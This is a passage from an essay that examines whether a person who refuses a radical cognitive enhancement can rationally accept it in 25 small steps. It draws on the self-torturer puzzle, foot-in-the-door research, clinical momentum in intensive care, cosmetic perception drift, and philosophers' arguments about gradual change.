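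The self-torturer has two such projects, making a decent amount of money and living relatively free of pain. Together they require him to take some of the payments and to stop before the pain becomes too bad. He may stop anywhere within that range. If he goes all the way to the top, he has acted irrationally, although no single turn of the dial was irrational. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, also argues that even if moving up would always best satisfy the man's preferences, it needn't always be what he ought to do.

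This account explains why a single offer differs from a series. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has mild back pain and is offered $100,000 for one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. He should take the money, because no more injections will follow. They also imagine a self-torturer who forgets every previous turn and has no reason to expect another. If he ends up in agony, he has merely been unlucky, while a man who knew about the series has been foolish. A clinic that doesn't disclose its later steps would put Ana partly in the forgetful man's position. She would remember the earlier steps, but she would judge each new one as if it were the last.

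The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that people don't really have projects of this kind. Less pain is always better, so according to the post it would be strange to aim for some vague level that is good enough. This is convincing for pain, but less so for Ana, who might want a life in which her family and her books still matter to her. She might feel that she either has such a life or doesn't, even if she couldn't say exactly how much attachment it takes.

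The practical advice is much the same whichever theory is right. The person has a range of reasonable places to stop and should pick one, even though nothing singles it out from the others. Having no special reason to stop at step six rather than step seven is therefore a poor reason to go on to step seven.

### When an enhancement becomes radical

The word "radical" creates a second heap problem. If a mind is not radically enhanced, then surely a mind 10% more capable isn't either. Ana could apply that rule 25 times and conclude that a mind 10.8 times as capable as her original one is only moderately enhanced.

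Brennan considers the objection that the paradox leaves the idea of radical enhancement without any foundation. He replies that people can recognise a heap without knowing when a collection of grains becomes one, and that they can recognise radical enhancement in the same way. Telepathy and running at 100 miles an hour are clear examples. He adds four signs that an enhancement is probably radical:

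- It gives someone an ability that no unenhanced human could have.
- It raises a serious question about whether their moral status has changed.
- It greatly changes how vulnerable they are, physically or mentally.
- It leaves enhanced and unenhanced people unable to relate to each other.

Only the first is necessary, and Brennan doesn't think even all four together would be a strict definition. For instance, an enhancement that let someone jump ten feet straight up would beat the human record of 5.4 feet that he cites, but it doesn't seem very radical.

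This is a good answer to anyone who claims that there is no such thing as radical enhancement. It is less help to someone deciding which step to refuse, because "greatly changes" and "unable to relate" are also vague. The necessary condition is firmer. Suppose the cleverest human alive were twice as capable as Ana was at the start (another invented figure). Her first seven steps would keep her below that level, so none of them could make her radically enhanced. She could therefore stop at step seven and be sure she had not been radically enhanced, without knowing exactly where radical enhancement begins. But by then she would have less than half of her attachment left, so if that is what worries her, she should stop sooner.

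Her reason for refusing also affects what she should do if she goes too far. Elson distinguishes a desire that is either satisfied or not from a desire for more or less of something. His example of the first kind is a shepherd who wants to build a cairn before dark. Once it is too late to finish, he may as well stop carrying stones. If Ana's only aim were to avoid being radically enhanced, she would be like the shepherd, and after crossing the line she would have no reason to refuse further steps. If she wants to keep as much of her attachment as she can, each further step still takes some of it away, so she has a reason to stop however late it is.

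### Why people let small changes pass

The self-torturer thinks carefully about each turn of the dial, but people often give small changes hardly any thought. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, describes how voters and legislators may accept a series of small laws that they would have rejected as a single large one. He distinguishes this from cases in which an early law changes people's attitudes to a later one. Here their attitudes may stay the same, and they accept each law because they don't pay it much attention.

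One of Volokh's examples is a proposed ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters have limited time for politics and would rather spend it on larger questions, so they ignore the proposal or follow the view of politicians, newspapers or interest groups they generally trust. Journalists prefer new stories, so they are unlikely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. Voters who dislike the ban may keep quiet because they don't want to look like extremists, and legislators may give way on it to win something they care about more. Volokh thinks much of this is reasonable, because investigating a small change is often a greater burden than the change itself.

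Ana could behave the same way for similar reasons, even if she cared about her books as much as ever. She would probably discuss the first procedure with her family at length and the ninth hardly at all. If the early ones went well, she might trust what the clinic told her about the later ones, and after agreeing eight times she might feel petty objecting to one more small change.

Some advocates of large changes plan on this kind of inattention. Volokh quotes the mayor of Stockton, California, who supported a ban on assault weapons and said on television that such change had to come "one step at a time". She expected that by the time people noticed, the change would have gone further than most of them wanted. Volokh leaves open whether she was right. His mostly hypothetical examples show how small changes might escape attention, but not how often they do.

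He suggests that people who fear a large change should by default refuse even small steps towards it, unless a step has really great benefits. Ana might also benefit from seeing a list of her total gains and losses so far before each procedure. The list would help the self-torturer less, because he already knows the total and still can't see what is wrong with the next step.

### Regret at the last setting

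The self-torturer and Gandhi would respond differently to an offer to undo everything. At the top of the dial, the self-torturer would give back his whole fortune to return to 0, but a Gandhi who had taken every pill would refuse to give back even a dollar to regain his old reluctance to kill.

From setting 11, the man in Elson's example wishes he had stopped at 10, and from setting 16 he wishes he had never started. His values don't change, so he would have made the same complaint at the beginning if someone had shown him where he would end up. Gandhi, by contrast, approves at the end because of values that the pills gave him.

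Ana would resemble Gandhi, because her steps wear away the attachment that would have made her regret them. At step 25 she would probably be content and decline to go back. Another clinic might raise her ability just as much without changing her love for her family, but make her slightly harder for them to understand at each step. After 25 steps she would love them as much as ever but be unable to hold a conversation with them, and she would regret it as the self-torturer regrets his pain.

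Even with the original clinic, Ana might have regrets along the way. By step seven she has lost a good deal and still cares enough to mind. If she ever wants to turn back, it will probably be around then, so someone who asked her only at the end might conclude that she never had doubts.

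## Evidence on what people accept by steps

Ana is hypothetical, like Gandhi's pill seller and the man with the dial. Predicting that a real Ana would keep saying yes requires the kind of evidence LaFollette's counsellor had about her client. Psychologists have studied pairs of requests since the 1960s, and doctors have described patients who ended up, by small steps, with treatments or facial changes they never wanted. None of these people were offered a mental enhancement, so their cases resemble Ana's only in part.

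### The pull of an earlier yes

The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments on the *foot-in-the-door* technique in 1966. Someone using the technique asks for a small favour first, to make agreement to a larger one more likely. The first experiment, as Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* recounts, involved 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California. The researchers asked each woman to let five or six men go through her cupboards for two hours and list her household products. When they asked this straight away, 22% of the women agreed. When they had phoned three days earlier with eight questions about soap, 53% agreed. In a second experiment, they asked people to put up a large, ugly sign on their front lawn reading "Drive Carefully". Only 17% agreed without an earlier request, but 76% did if someone else had asked them two weeks before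 to display a tiny sign about safe driving. An earlier petition on a different subject, keeping California beautiful, raised the figure to 47%.

Freedman and Fraser decided at random which women got the earlier call, so the groups should have been alike in other ways. This means that at least about 31 in every 100 women would have turned the men away if asked outright but let them in after the questions about soap. The figures include women who refused the small favour, so the difference did not come from selecting the more obliging ones.

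Later results are much weaker. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), gives a correlation of only 0.17 between getting a small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of the people in an experiment agreed overall, that would mean roughly 58% agreeing after a small request and 42% without one. The correlation for the cupboard experiment works out at 0.32. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original study in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013, and reported the results in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*. The small request increased agreement in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and ten years later it made no significant difference in either country. The nonsignificant results don't prove that there was no effect, but the later studies are a reason not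 to expect the 1966 figures from a clinic's patients today. The technique also seems to need a topic that appeals to people's wish to help others, while Ana's offers mostly benefit her.

The usual explanation for the effect is self-perception. People learn what they are like partly by noticing what they do, so a woman who has answered questions about soap may conclude that she is the sort of person who helps with surveys. This small change in how she sees herself comes from agreeing, not from anything the survey does to her. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) lists self-perception as one of six processes that can affect the result. The others include commitment, a wish to be consistent, and reactance, the resentment people feel when pressed.

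Dolinski (2009) doubts the self-perception account because people get several requests on an ordinary day, grant some and refuse others. They shouldn't infer much about themselves from one small favour to a stranger. This objection is weaker against a chain, since by the eleventh offer Ana would have granted the same kind of request from the same clinic ten times.

A clear sense of who she is might not protect Ana, either. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some students to sign a letter to the president in support of aid for the homeless, and a few days later phoned to ask for help with a food drive. The earlier letter made students with a clear idea of themselves more likely to help. Perhaps such people take more notice of what their actions imply. But Ana's idea of herself includes her love of books, and the experiment did not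 test what happens when an earlier yes conflicts with something a person loves.

The timing of the larger request also matters. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or someone new make the larger request, either immediately or two days later. Agreeing to a small request first made people more likely to agree to the larger one, except when the same person asked immediately. In that case, they were less likely to agree than people who hadn't been asked for anything small. A clinic that spaced out its offers would avoid this problem.

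All these experiments used two requests, and a chain of 25 is much harder to complete. If 95% of those still taking part accepted each new step, only 28% would reach the end. For half to reach it, more than 97% would have to accept each time. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, is closer in length, with 30 steps. Volunteers believed they were giving another man electric shocks that began at 15 volts and rose by 15 at a time, and 26 out of 40 went all the way to 450. But an experimenter was telling them to continue, and Milgram had no comparison group that started at 450 volts, so the result can't show how much the small steps contributed.

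### What happens after an earlier no

Ana begins by refusing something large, as people do in the opposite technique, *door-in-the-face*. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for one afternoon, and half agreed. Among students asked only about the zoo trip, 17% agreed. Cialdini proposed that people treat the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a repetition about 45 years later with 410 people on the University of Cologne's campus, which produced almost the same pattern.

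The average effect across many studies is again small. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* reports a correlation of 0.14 for what people said they would do (89 comparisons) and 0.08 for what they did (53 comparisons). *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports that the technique works only when the second request follows quickly.

If the clinic made its 10% offer a few minutes after Ana refused the whole procedure, she might see the smaller offer as a concession. This could help explain why she accepted the first offer, but hardly why she accepted the twentieth. It also means that a firm refusal does little to protect a person from accepting the smaller offer that follows, and may even make them slightly more likely to accept it.

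### How well people foresee changes in their values

Neither technique needs a person's values to change much. Where values do change, the foresighted Ana stops after four steps because she can predict how her later selves will choose. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested how well people predict changes in themselves in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' reports, since both concerned the years from 30 to 40. People of all ages tended to predict less change than those ten years older reported. They seemed to believe that they had changed a good deal in the past but would change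 little in the future.

In another of the studies, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see, now, the band that was their favourite ten years ago. Someone who wrongly expects their values to stay the same would be prone to naive choice, because they would see no need to limit their later choices in advance.

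However, the older group in this comparison might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked their personality results against a separate study that had tested the same people about ten years apart, and the actual changes were similar to the reported ones. Ana's case depends on values, which this check did not cover.

A more serious criticism is that a sensible person can appear to have the illusion. Suppose a woman rates how much she cares about ten things, and knows that each rating will move by one point over the next decade, but not in which direction. Her best guess for each is its present level, so she appears to predict no change, although she expects ten points of it in total. The researchers also asked people whether their favourite music or best friend would stay the same, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. If each of five favourites has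 a 40% chance of changing, the best answer for each is "the same", even though she should expect two of them to change. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, since someone who thought she might well lose interest in the band could offer less.

Even if the illusion is real, it concerns ordinary change over ten years, which nobody describes to people in advance. But the clinic tells Ana what each step will take away. She may still fail to imagine what caring less would be like, but she can't overlook that it will happen.

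### Treatments accepted one at a time

Intensive care offers closer parallels, because some patients there refuse a condition in advance and then reach it through treatments that they or their families accept. *Clinical Momentum in the Intensive Care Unit* (Kruser, Cox and Schwarze, 2017) uses the term *clinical momentum* for the tendency of treatment to continue. In its example, a 76-year-old woman with lung and heart disease comes into hospital with pneumonia. She wants doctors to resuscitate her if necessary, but does not want machines to keep her alive "for a long time". Over the following days, she receives a ventilator, a line into a large vein, dialysis, a blood transfusion and an examination of her lungs with a camera. Her husband consents to the invasive procedures.

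On day 11 the doctors bring up a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe for long-term ventilation. They see it as a turning point. Her husband remembers that she did not want to depend on machines, but he can't see how this procedure differs from the earlier ones, and he doesn't want to give up after they have been through so much. He also no longer knows what she meant by "a long time".

Her wishes haven't changed, so value drift is not the problem. Each treatment responds to a particular abnormal result, and the staff follow their usual routine without asking where it is leading. A second pneumonia lowers her chances of recovery, but everyone treats it as one more thing to fix. Kruser and colleagues also suspect a sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because of what they have already put in. The case therefore combines unnoticed steps with pressure to continue because of earlier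 consent. Her refusal was vague, which makes both worse. If she had said ten days, her husband would have known on day 11 that they had passed her limit.

Another of their examples matches the order of events in Ana's case more closely. Some patients with chronic kidney disease decide against haemodialysis, later go into hospital for an unrelated illness, and leave with the access to their blood vessels that haemodialysis requires.

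It is hard to say how often momentum is to blame. Kruser and colleagues cite a study of almost 1,500 adults with prolonged critical illness, in which two-thirds of the patients who preferred palliative care reported treatment that conflicted with that preference. Such treatment is evidently common, but it could also happen because doctors never asked what patients wanted. Kruser and colleagues' paper proposes a model and does not measure its effects. Chapple (2018) points out that social scientists had already described much of what the paper covers, and adds ritual and the way hospitals are paid as possible causes. Payment matters for Ana too, since a clinic that earns money from every step has a reason to offer her the next one, whatever she is like.

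The hospital cases differ from Ana's because a relative often gives the consent, and refusing a treatment may mean that the patient dies within days. If Ana refuses step eleven, she keeps everything she has and only misses a gain, which ought to make it easier for her to stop.

### Trials with an end date

A large American trial called SUPPORT, reported in 1995, tried to reduce invasive treatment near death by improving communication and found no benefit. According to Kruser and colleagues, its investigators concluded that hospitals can accommodate a patient with strong views, but most patients and families go along with what is usual.

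A *time-limited trial* changes the usual practice. As *Admission to intensive care* explains, doctors and family agree to try treatment for a fixed period, then continue it if the patient has responded and withdraw it if it is failing. For *Evaluation of Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* (2021), Chang, Neville and colleagues trained doctors at three public hospitals in California to make such trials their normal approach. They compared 113 patients from before the training with 96 from after it. The doctors thought all of these patients were unlikely to benefit much from intensive care.

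| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Families who had a formal meeting | 60% | 96% |
| Median days until the first meeting | 5.5 | 1 |
| Observed meetings that covered the patient's values | 47% | 98% |
| Median days in intensive care | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Patients on a ventilator | 86% | 73% |
| Patients with a central venous catheter | 72% | 40% |
| Patients who died in hospital | 58% | 58% |

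The patients spent less time in intensive care and had fewer invasive procedures, with no visible rise in deaths. Stays became shorter mainly among those who died. Families were about equally satisfied before and after, though only 69 people answered the satisfaction survey.

Chang and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so something else that changed in the hospitals at the same time might explain the shorter stays. The fall in length of stay remained after they adjusted for differences between the two groups. But the training had several parts, and holding meetings on the first day rather than the sixth may account for much of the fall by itself. A shorter stay also doesn't prove that patients got the care they wanted. In a broader meta-analysis, *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, none of the types of intervention significantly changed the length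 of stay. Researchers are still working out how to run such trials well. In *The ICU Care Plan*, Mortenson, McCartney and colleagues (2025), including Kruser, describe the design of a tool to support these trials for older patients.

Hospitals also use a stricter kind of limit called a *ceiling of care*, which sets in advance how far treatment will go. *Ceiling of Care in Acute Care Settings* cites a study of patients whose orders were for comfort measures only, in which 1.2% went into intensive care and none received cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Such limits evidently hold, perhaps because the staff enforce them rather than the patient. The same review cites research from the COVID-19 pandemic in which patients with a restrictive ceiling died at more than four times the rate of others. Much of that difference is probably because doctors tend to set ceilings for the sickest people, but an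 enforced limit will sometimes prevent a treatment that would have helped.

Ana could agree to a trial of six steps followed by a review. The family in intensive care can carry out such a review properly because the ventilator hasn't changed what they care about. But after six steps Ana would have only 53% of her old attachment, and she might well judge the trial a success. She would do better to write down beforehand what would count as failure, in terms someone else could check, such as no longer wanting to visit her family.

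### When a new face becomes the normal one

In cosmetic medicine, the steps can change how patients judge their own looks. Gupta, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *The ethics of cosmetic overtreatment*, describe *perception drift*, in which people who have repeated treatments gradually lose touch with their original image of themselves. Each result becomes the new baseline, and they begin to notice other flaws. The San Diego clinic Cosmetic Laser Dermatology, whose dermatologist Sabrina Fabi coined the term, gives the example of a patient who has filler in her cheekbones. She then dislikes her jawline, decides that her lips are too thin for her cheeks, and finally notices a double chin. Patients like her may want to look natural at first but end up no longer looking like themselves.

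These are clinicians' impressions, without figures, from a clinic that sells the treatments it discusses. But two laboratory studies have tested part of the idea. In *Aesthetic Delusions* (2021), Goldie, Cumming and colleagues, including Fabi, showed 48 women photographs of faces with very full or very thin lips. The women rated other faces for attractiveness and naturalness before and after. Those who had seen full lips came to prefer fuller lips than before, and those who had seen thin lips came to prefer thinner ones.

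Alais, Stephens and Taubert (2025), in *Distortions of lip size bias perceived facial attractiveness*, found a similar shift in 32 psychology students. The study used seven lip sizes, with the natural one in the middle. Students looked for 15 seconds at a face with lips two sizes above natural, with short reminders later, and rated faces for attractiveness. Their favourite size rose by 0.42 of a size when they rated the same face and by 0.15 when they rated a different one. The larger figure is probably more relevant to patients, who see their own faces every day.

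Alais and colleagues worry that this could become a cycle, with each enlargement coming to look normal until only a further one looks attractive. Their results are better evidence that enlarged lips come to look normal than that people then want larger ones. The students' favourite size moved about a fifth as far from natural as the lips they had been looking at, so they still preferred smaller lips than those. A patient who adapted in the same way would grow used to her new lips without wanting bigger ones. She would need another reason to continue, such as a constant supply of exaggerated faces online, or the habit of turning to the next flaw that the clinic describes. Similarly, Ana stops minding what she has lost because her attachment to it fades, but she goes on accepting because there is always another gain on offer.

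The women in Goldie and colleagues' study changed their ratings of attractiveness, but their ratings of naturalness did not change significantly. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a small change in naturalness ratings. Still, the result suggests that one standard can shift while a related one stays the same, and a limit meant to stop a chain of small consents needs a standard that stays the same. A patient might do better to ask whether her face still looks natural than whether she likes it.

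*Cosmetic Laser Dermatology* recommends comparing the patient's current face with photographs from before her first treatment. This shows her the total change since she started, not just the change since her last treatment. She may still prefer her current face after seeing the photographs.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have compared offering people an enhancement in steps with offering the same enhancement all at once. Freedman and Fraser came close, but they studied favours and used only two requests. The medical cases involve many steps and real stakes, but no group in them was offered everything at the start.

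Researchers could run a safe version with evening classes. Suppose they offer free, intensive language tuition to adults who value their evenings with friends or books. The endpoint is 20 hours of tuition a week, which most people would presumably refuse. Participants would join one of four groups at random:

- The *all-at-once* group gets a single offer of 20 hours a week.
- The *stepwise* group gets an offer of two more hours every fortnight, up to 20.
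- The *running-total* group gets the same offers, each with a record of the evenings given up so far.
- The *automatic* group agrees on joining to a schedule that rises to ten hours, and gets separate offers only after that.

If more people reached 20 hours in the stepwise group than in the all-at-once group, the chain of small consents would have increased acceptance. If the running-total group stopped sooner than the stepwise group, part of the reason would be that people hadn't noticed how the steps added up. The automatic group tests whether agreeing to earlier steps makes people more likely to agree to later ones. Its members reach ten hours with four fewer chances to refuse, so if the stepwise group still had more people at 20 hours, their earlier agreements would be the most likely explanation.

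To detect changed values, the researchers would ask everyone at the start, middle and end how much friends and reading mattered to them. At the end they would also offer a free return to no tuition. People who had merely lost count should want to go back once they saw the total, while people whose values had changed should want to stay. Some might also stay because 20 hours was easier than they had feared. They would be like Fred with the wrong box, so the researchers would need to record what each person had expected.

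Half of the participants in the stepwise groups should be asked at the outset whether they would accept 20 hours, to check that they refuse it. The other half should not be asked, in case refusing makes them more willing to accept the first small offer. If about half of people accepted, and the steps had as much effect as a small first request has on average, around 130 people per group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, though keeping them all for 20 weeks would be difficult.

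Language classes can only leave less time for friends and books, whereas Ana's procedure makes her care less about them. Antidepressants are a closer comparison, because doctors often raise the dose gradually and some patients report that the drugs blunt their feelings. Researchers could ask patients before treatment how much blunting they would accept, then ask again at each dose to see whether their limit changed.

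## Whether free and gradual steps make radical enhancement acceptable

If that experiment showed that people accept by steps what they refuse at once, it would not show that the steps are a trap. Some philosophers who are open to radical enhancement think small, freely chosen steps are the best way to reach it. On this view, Ana may have been right to refuse the single large procedure and still have nothing to regret about the 25 small ones.

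### A right to many small changes

Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, starts from Aristotle's remark that someone who wants the best for a friend should not wish for the friend to become a god, because the friend would not survive the change and a god would take their place. The same might be true of becoming posthuman, which means having abilities far beyond any human's. People arguably have a right to do what they like with their own bodies, but that right doesn't allow a woman to enhance her neighbour. It also doesn't allow her to enhance herself if the procedure would end her existence and leave a new person in her body, and the new person never agreed to it.

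Walker's answer is *gradualism*, the view that a person can survive a radical change if it happens slowly enough. Children turn into adults over many years, and nobody thinks the child has died. Adding many neurons to someone's brain in one operation might destroy that person, but adding the same number a few at a time could perhaps be safe. So a person who could not claim a right to become posthuman overnight could still claim a right to become posthuman through a series of small interventions, provided that the person was rational, informed and not coerced.

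Walker says this is only a sketch, and one of his examples casts doubt on whether the steps need to be slow. He imagines an island people, the Lamarkians, whose babies turn into adults overnight at two days old and wake up speaking the language. If the baby and the adult are the same person, a sudden change need not end anyone's existence. Ana could then claim the same right to the whole procedure at once as to a series of steps.

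The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for many people, gives a fuller list of what would help someone remain themselves. He thinks the case is strongest if the change meets seven conditions. Ana's chain meets some of them:

| Bostrom's condition | Ana's chain |
|---|---|
| (a) The change adds or improves capacities and sacrifices none | Doubtful, if loving these people and books is a capacity |
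| (b) It happens gradually over a long period | Yes, if the clinic spaces out the steps |
| (c) The person freely and competently chooses each step | Freely, yes |
| (d) The new capacities leave room to use the old ones at times | Probably, since she can still read the books |
| (e) The person keeps their memories and many of their basic desires | Memories yes, but only 7% of her attachment |
| (f) They keep many of their old relationships | Unlikely |
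| (g) The change fits their life story and their view of themselves | Not as the first self sees it |

Only (b) and (c) concern how the change happens. The rest concern what the person still has during and after it, and Ana does badly on most of those. Bostrom's list therefore gives little support to the idea that a change is acceptable simply because it was gradual and free.

Bostrom adds that a transformation could miss some of the conditions and still preserve enough for the person to survive it, and that we shouldn't judge technology more strictly than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion. That seems fair, because people survive conversions even when they lose most of their friends. But Bostrom also thinks a person could survive a transformation and be worse off for it. He imagines a Mr Bloggs who is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes,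 and she deeply wishes that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might make him healthier and wiser and still be bad for him overall. Bostrom treats this as an unusual case, since an enhanced person could keep most commitments, often more reliably than before. Ana's case is unusual too, because her procedure weakens the commitment itself.

### What she can know about each step

Bostrom's condition (c) requires competent choices as well as free ones. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, doubt that anyone can choose certain enhancements competently. They argue that a choice is rational by a person's own values only if the person has enough relevant information, and that some enhancements may be impossible to understand before experiencing them. They compare someone choosing such an enhancement to a game-show contestant who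 has to choose between a fluffy orange box and a shiny purple one. She knows a good deal about the boxes, but nothing that helps her work out which holds more money.

Small steps help with this problem. After the first procedure, Ana knows what it is like to gain a tenth in ability and lose a tenth of her attachment, and the second will presumably be similar. This is probably the best thing about gradual enhancement, and one reason Blackford wants any path to radical enhancement to go through moderate enhancement, with "successive stocktakes, decision points, and iterations". He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's contrast between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to be a doctor and has met doctors, while a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is having an adventure. For now, radical enhancement could only be a risky adventure.

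Ana gains this knowledge too late for her first self, who has to judge the endpoint without having experienced any of it. Once Ana knows what condition 10 is like, she judges it by the values she has at that point. Each of her choices might still be better informed than a choice to have the whole procedure at once. Blackford has in mind a much slower process, which he describes as the work of more than one generation.

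### Brennan's steps across generations

Brennan accepts much of Agar's case against radical enhancement, including the worry that an adult who underwent it might lose their values and their sense of who they are. He thinks Agar has shown only that people should avoid *radically enhancing effects*, changes that are radical for the person who goes through them. He therefore proposes repeated moderate enhancements spread over many generations, so that nobody goes through such a change. This plan does not defend Ana's chain, in which one person takes all the steps.

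Babies would still be a problem, because a child born without enhancements would need all the earlier ones as well as the newest. Brennan therefore adds three caveats:

1. The effects of any new enhancements must be moderate compared with the person's own baseline.
2. Doctors should measure that baseline at "2 + years" of age.
3. Some enhancements must come before birth or in early childhood.

He allows large changes so early because a very young child has little identity to lose. Most people remember nothing from before age three.

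The second caveat is ambiguous about the baseline. Brennan presumably means something like the level the child was on course to reach, since ordinary growing up would break the rule if the baseline were a toddler's actual abilities. He can't mean that a clinic may take a new baseline at any age after two, because it could then measure Ana again before every procedure, and all 25 steps would count as moderate. That would defeat the purpose of the caveats, which is to prevent any one person from experiencing a radical effect, and he writes elsewhere that the changes should be moderate "for any one agent".

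On that reading, Ana's chain violates the first caveat. If we again assume that the cleverest person alive is twice as capable as Ana was at the start, Ana would have to stop after seven steps at the latest, and sooner if losing half of her attachment counts as a radical effect on its own. If every generation of her family took seven steps, her great-granddaughter would be the first to pass the endpoint that Ana refused.

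The great-granddaughter would not have lost what Ana was afraid of losing, because she would never have loved Ana's books and then stopped caring about them. She would have grown up with a different mind and probably with different books. Brennan concedes that later generations might be unable to relate to their ancestors and that this would be a loss, but he thinks people could see it as part of the progress they had chosen together. Whether or not he is right, that is a loss to humanity that no one person goes through, whereas Ana would go through all of it if she took every step herself.

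Her chain does involve more consent than Brennan's. Some of his steps happen before birth or in infancy, so the people they affect can't agree to them. Walker thinks experiments in enhancement should, if possible, begin with adult volunteers for this reason. Brennan wants democratic participation at every stage, with each generation free to stop, but a vote among adults doesn't mean their children have consented. Making changes so early is also part of how his plan protects people from losing what they love, since they have formed few attachments by then.

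Brennan makes an exception for someone who refuses every enhancement while the rest of society becomes enhanced, and who later wants to catch up. He would let this person become radically enhanced within one life, after an assessment of their physical and mental health and a full consent process that explained the risks. He compares this to voluntary euthanasia, and writes that such people may rightly choose to "psychologically euthanise" themselves. His proposal therefore lets an adult become radically enhanced, but only if they agree to the whole change and to what they might lose. The clinic asked Ana for that agreement at the start, and she refused.

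### Whether dementia is a fair comparison

In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher pressed Agar about gradual change in which each stage keeps a strong link to the one before, as when a zygote becomes an infant and an infant becomes an adult. Agar replied with the case of slow dementia, but dementia must resemble enhancement closely enough for us to use that case to judge whether Ana's endpoint is bad.

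Dementia takes away abilities, including the ability to make decisions, and gives nothing in return, while Ana gains something she wants at every step. Danaher doubts that one stage of a life should generally have authority over another, but he accepts that we should probably follow a person's earlier wishes when illness has taken away their ability to decide. Ana keeps that ability, so incapacity can't justify overruling her later self.

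Dementia may in one respect threaten a relationship less than enhancement does. Davies points out that a partner with dementia may need care and is often less aware of the gulf between the two of them, and both can help keep a couple together. Many such relationships change greatly without losing their value. An enhanced partner would not need care and would presumably notice the gulf.

Agar's comparison is closest when he writes about memory. As Danaher recounts in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Agar discusses reports that Ronald Reagan forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar guesses that Reagan had lost the background knowledge he needed to piece the memories together. A radically enhanced woman would probably have excellent records of her past, but she might find nothing in them worth recalling. She would have lost touch with her old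 life through lack of interest rather than illness. If Ana's fear is that she will stop caring, that difference won't comfort her much. But she could still build a new life that she cared about, so her endpoint could be a real loss and still be far less bad than dementia.

Davies has an example that fits Ana's case better. A young couple, deeply in love, go into politics. The work gradually draws them apart, until their marriage is a convenient way to look stable to voters. They don't regret the change, and they look back on their early love as naive. Davies thinks that if they had foreseen this at the beginning, they would have had strong reasons to resist it. Like Ana, they stay fully competent and may well get much of what they wanted.

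He usefully distinguishes whether a change is gradual or sudden from whether it is moderate or radical, so a series of moderate changes can be worth resisting even if none of them is regrettable by itself. He also sees some value in slow change, because it lets partners influence each other as they change. Ana's family could tell her after six steps that she had become distant, and she might listen. A gradual process might therefore lead somewhere better than a sudden one. That is a reason to expect her to stop early or change course, but it doesn't make the original endpoint any more acceptable if she reaches it.

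### Whether enhancement is like growing up

People who defend radical enhancement prefer to compare it with growing up. Adults have lost interest in most of what they loved at six, and hardly anyone thinks they should have stayed six. Bostrom adds that if people normally went on to become posthuman, we would think it a misfortune when someone did not.

Agar replies that most children expect and want to grow up. They love their toys but are also excited about doing what their parents do. Their choices can therefore be judged from the standpoint of the adults they will become, which is why responsible parents don't let eight-year-olds marry or join the army. He calls this a "contingent claim" about human children, and accepts that it would also apply to adults who expected to be radically enhanced. Adults who don't expect it can refuse to have their love for a husband or wife judged from the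 standpoint of an imagined posthuman.

This would give Ana an odd reason to avoid learning what she would do. Suppose the clinic showed her good evidence that she would take all 25 steps. She would then expect to be radically enhanced, and by Agar's reasoning she might have to start deferring to the woman she would become. But a man who learns that he will probably develop dementia doesn't have to defer to the wishes he will have then. Expecting a change can't be enough to require deference, so the children's case must depend mostly on their wish to grow up.

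Yet that wish doesn't seem to settle the matter either. If an eight-year-old sincerely refused to grow up, few parents would agree to a drug that kept the child at eight forever. Davies reports that Agar thinks it would be unwise to take such a "Peter Pan" pill. A better explanation is that children can't yet make a settled decision about the rest of their lives. Agar relies on this too, since he defines adulthood as the stage at which a person has the resources to make final plans. Ana has reached that stage, which is a reason to respect her refusal that doesn't apply to the child's.

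Danaher objects that this definition nearly decides the argument in advance, because it makes adulthood the last stage at which anyone would need to change their plans. One could also reply that an enhanced Ana would be even better at making plans. Agar could answer that once someone is competent, extra intelligence brings no extra authority. For example, a brilliant neighbour has no more right than a dull one to choose Ana's friends. This answer is persuasive for neighbours but harder to apply to a cleverer version of Ana herself.

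Agar also worries about the comparison because enhancement might never reach anything like adulthood. Each enhanced self might want a further enhancement, and the person would spend their life preparing for the next stage. In reply, Davies imagines an endless beach that gets slightly nicer the further one walks. A few people might walk for ever, but most would eventually choose a spot and sit down, knowing that the choice was a little arbitrary. His answer works for anyone who keeps their reasons for stopping. The people on the beach want to swim and lie in the sun as much after a mile as they did at the start, but each of Ana's steps takes away part of her reason to stop.

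### How much weight present values deserve

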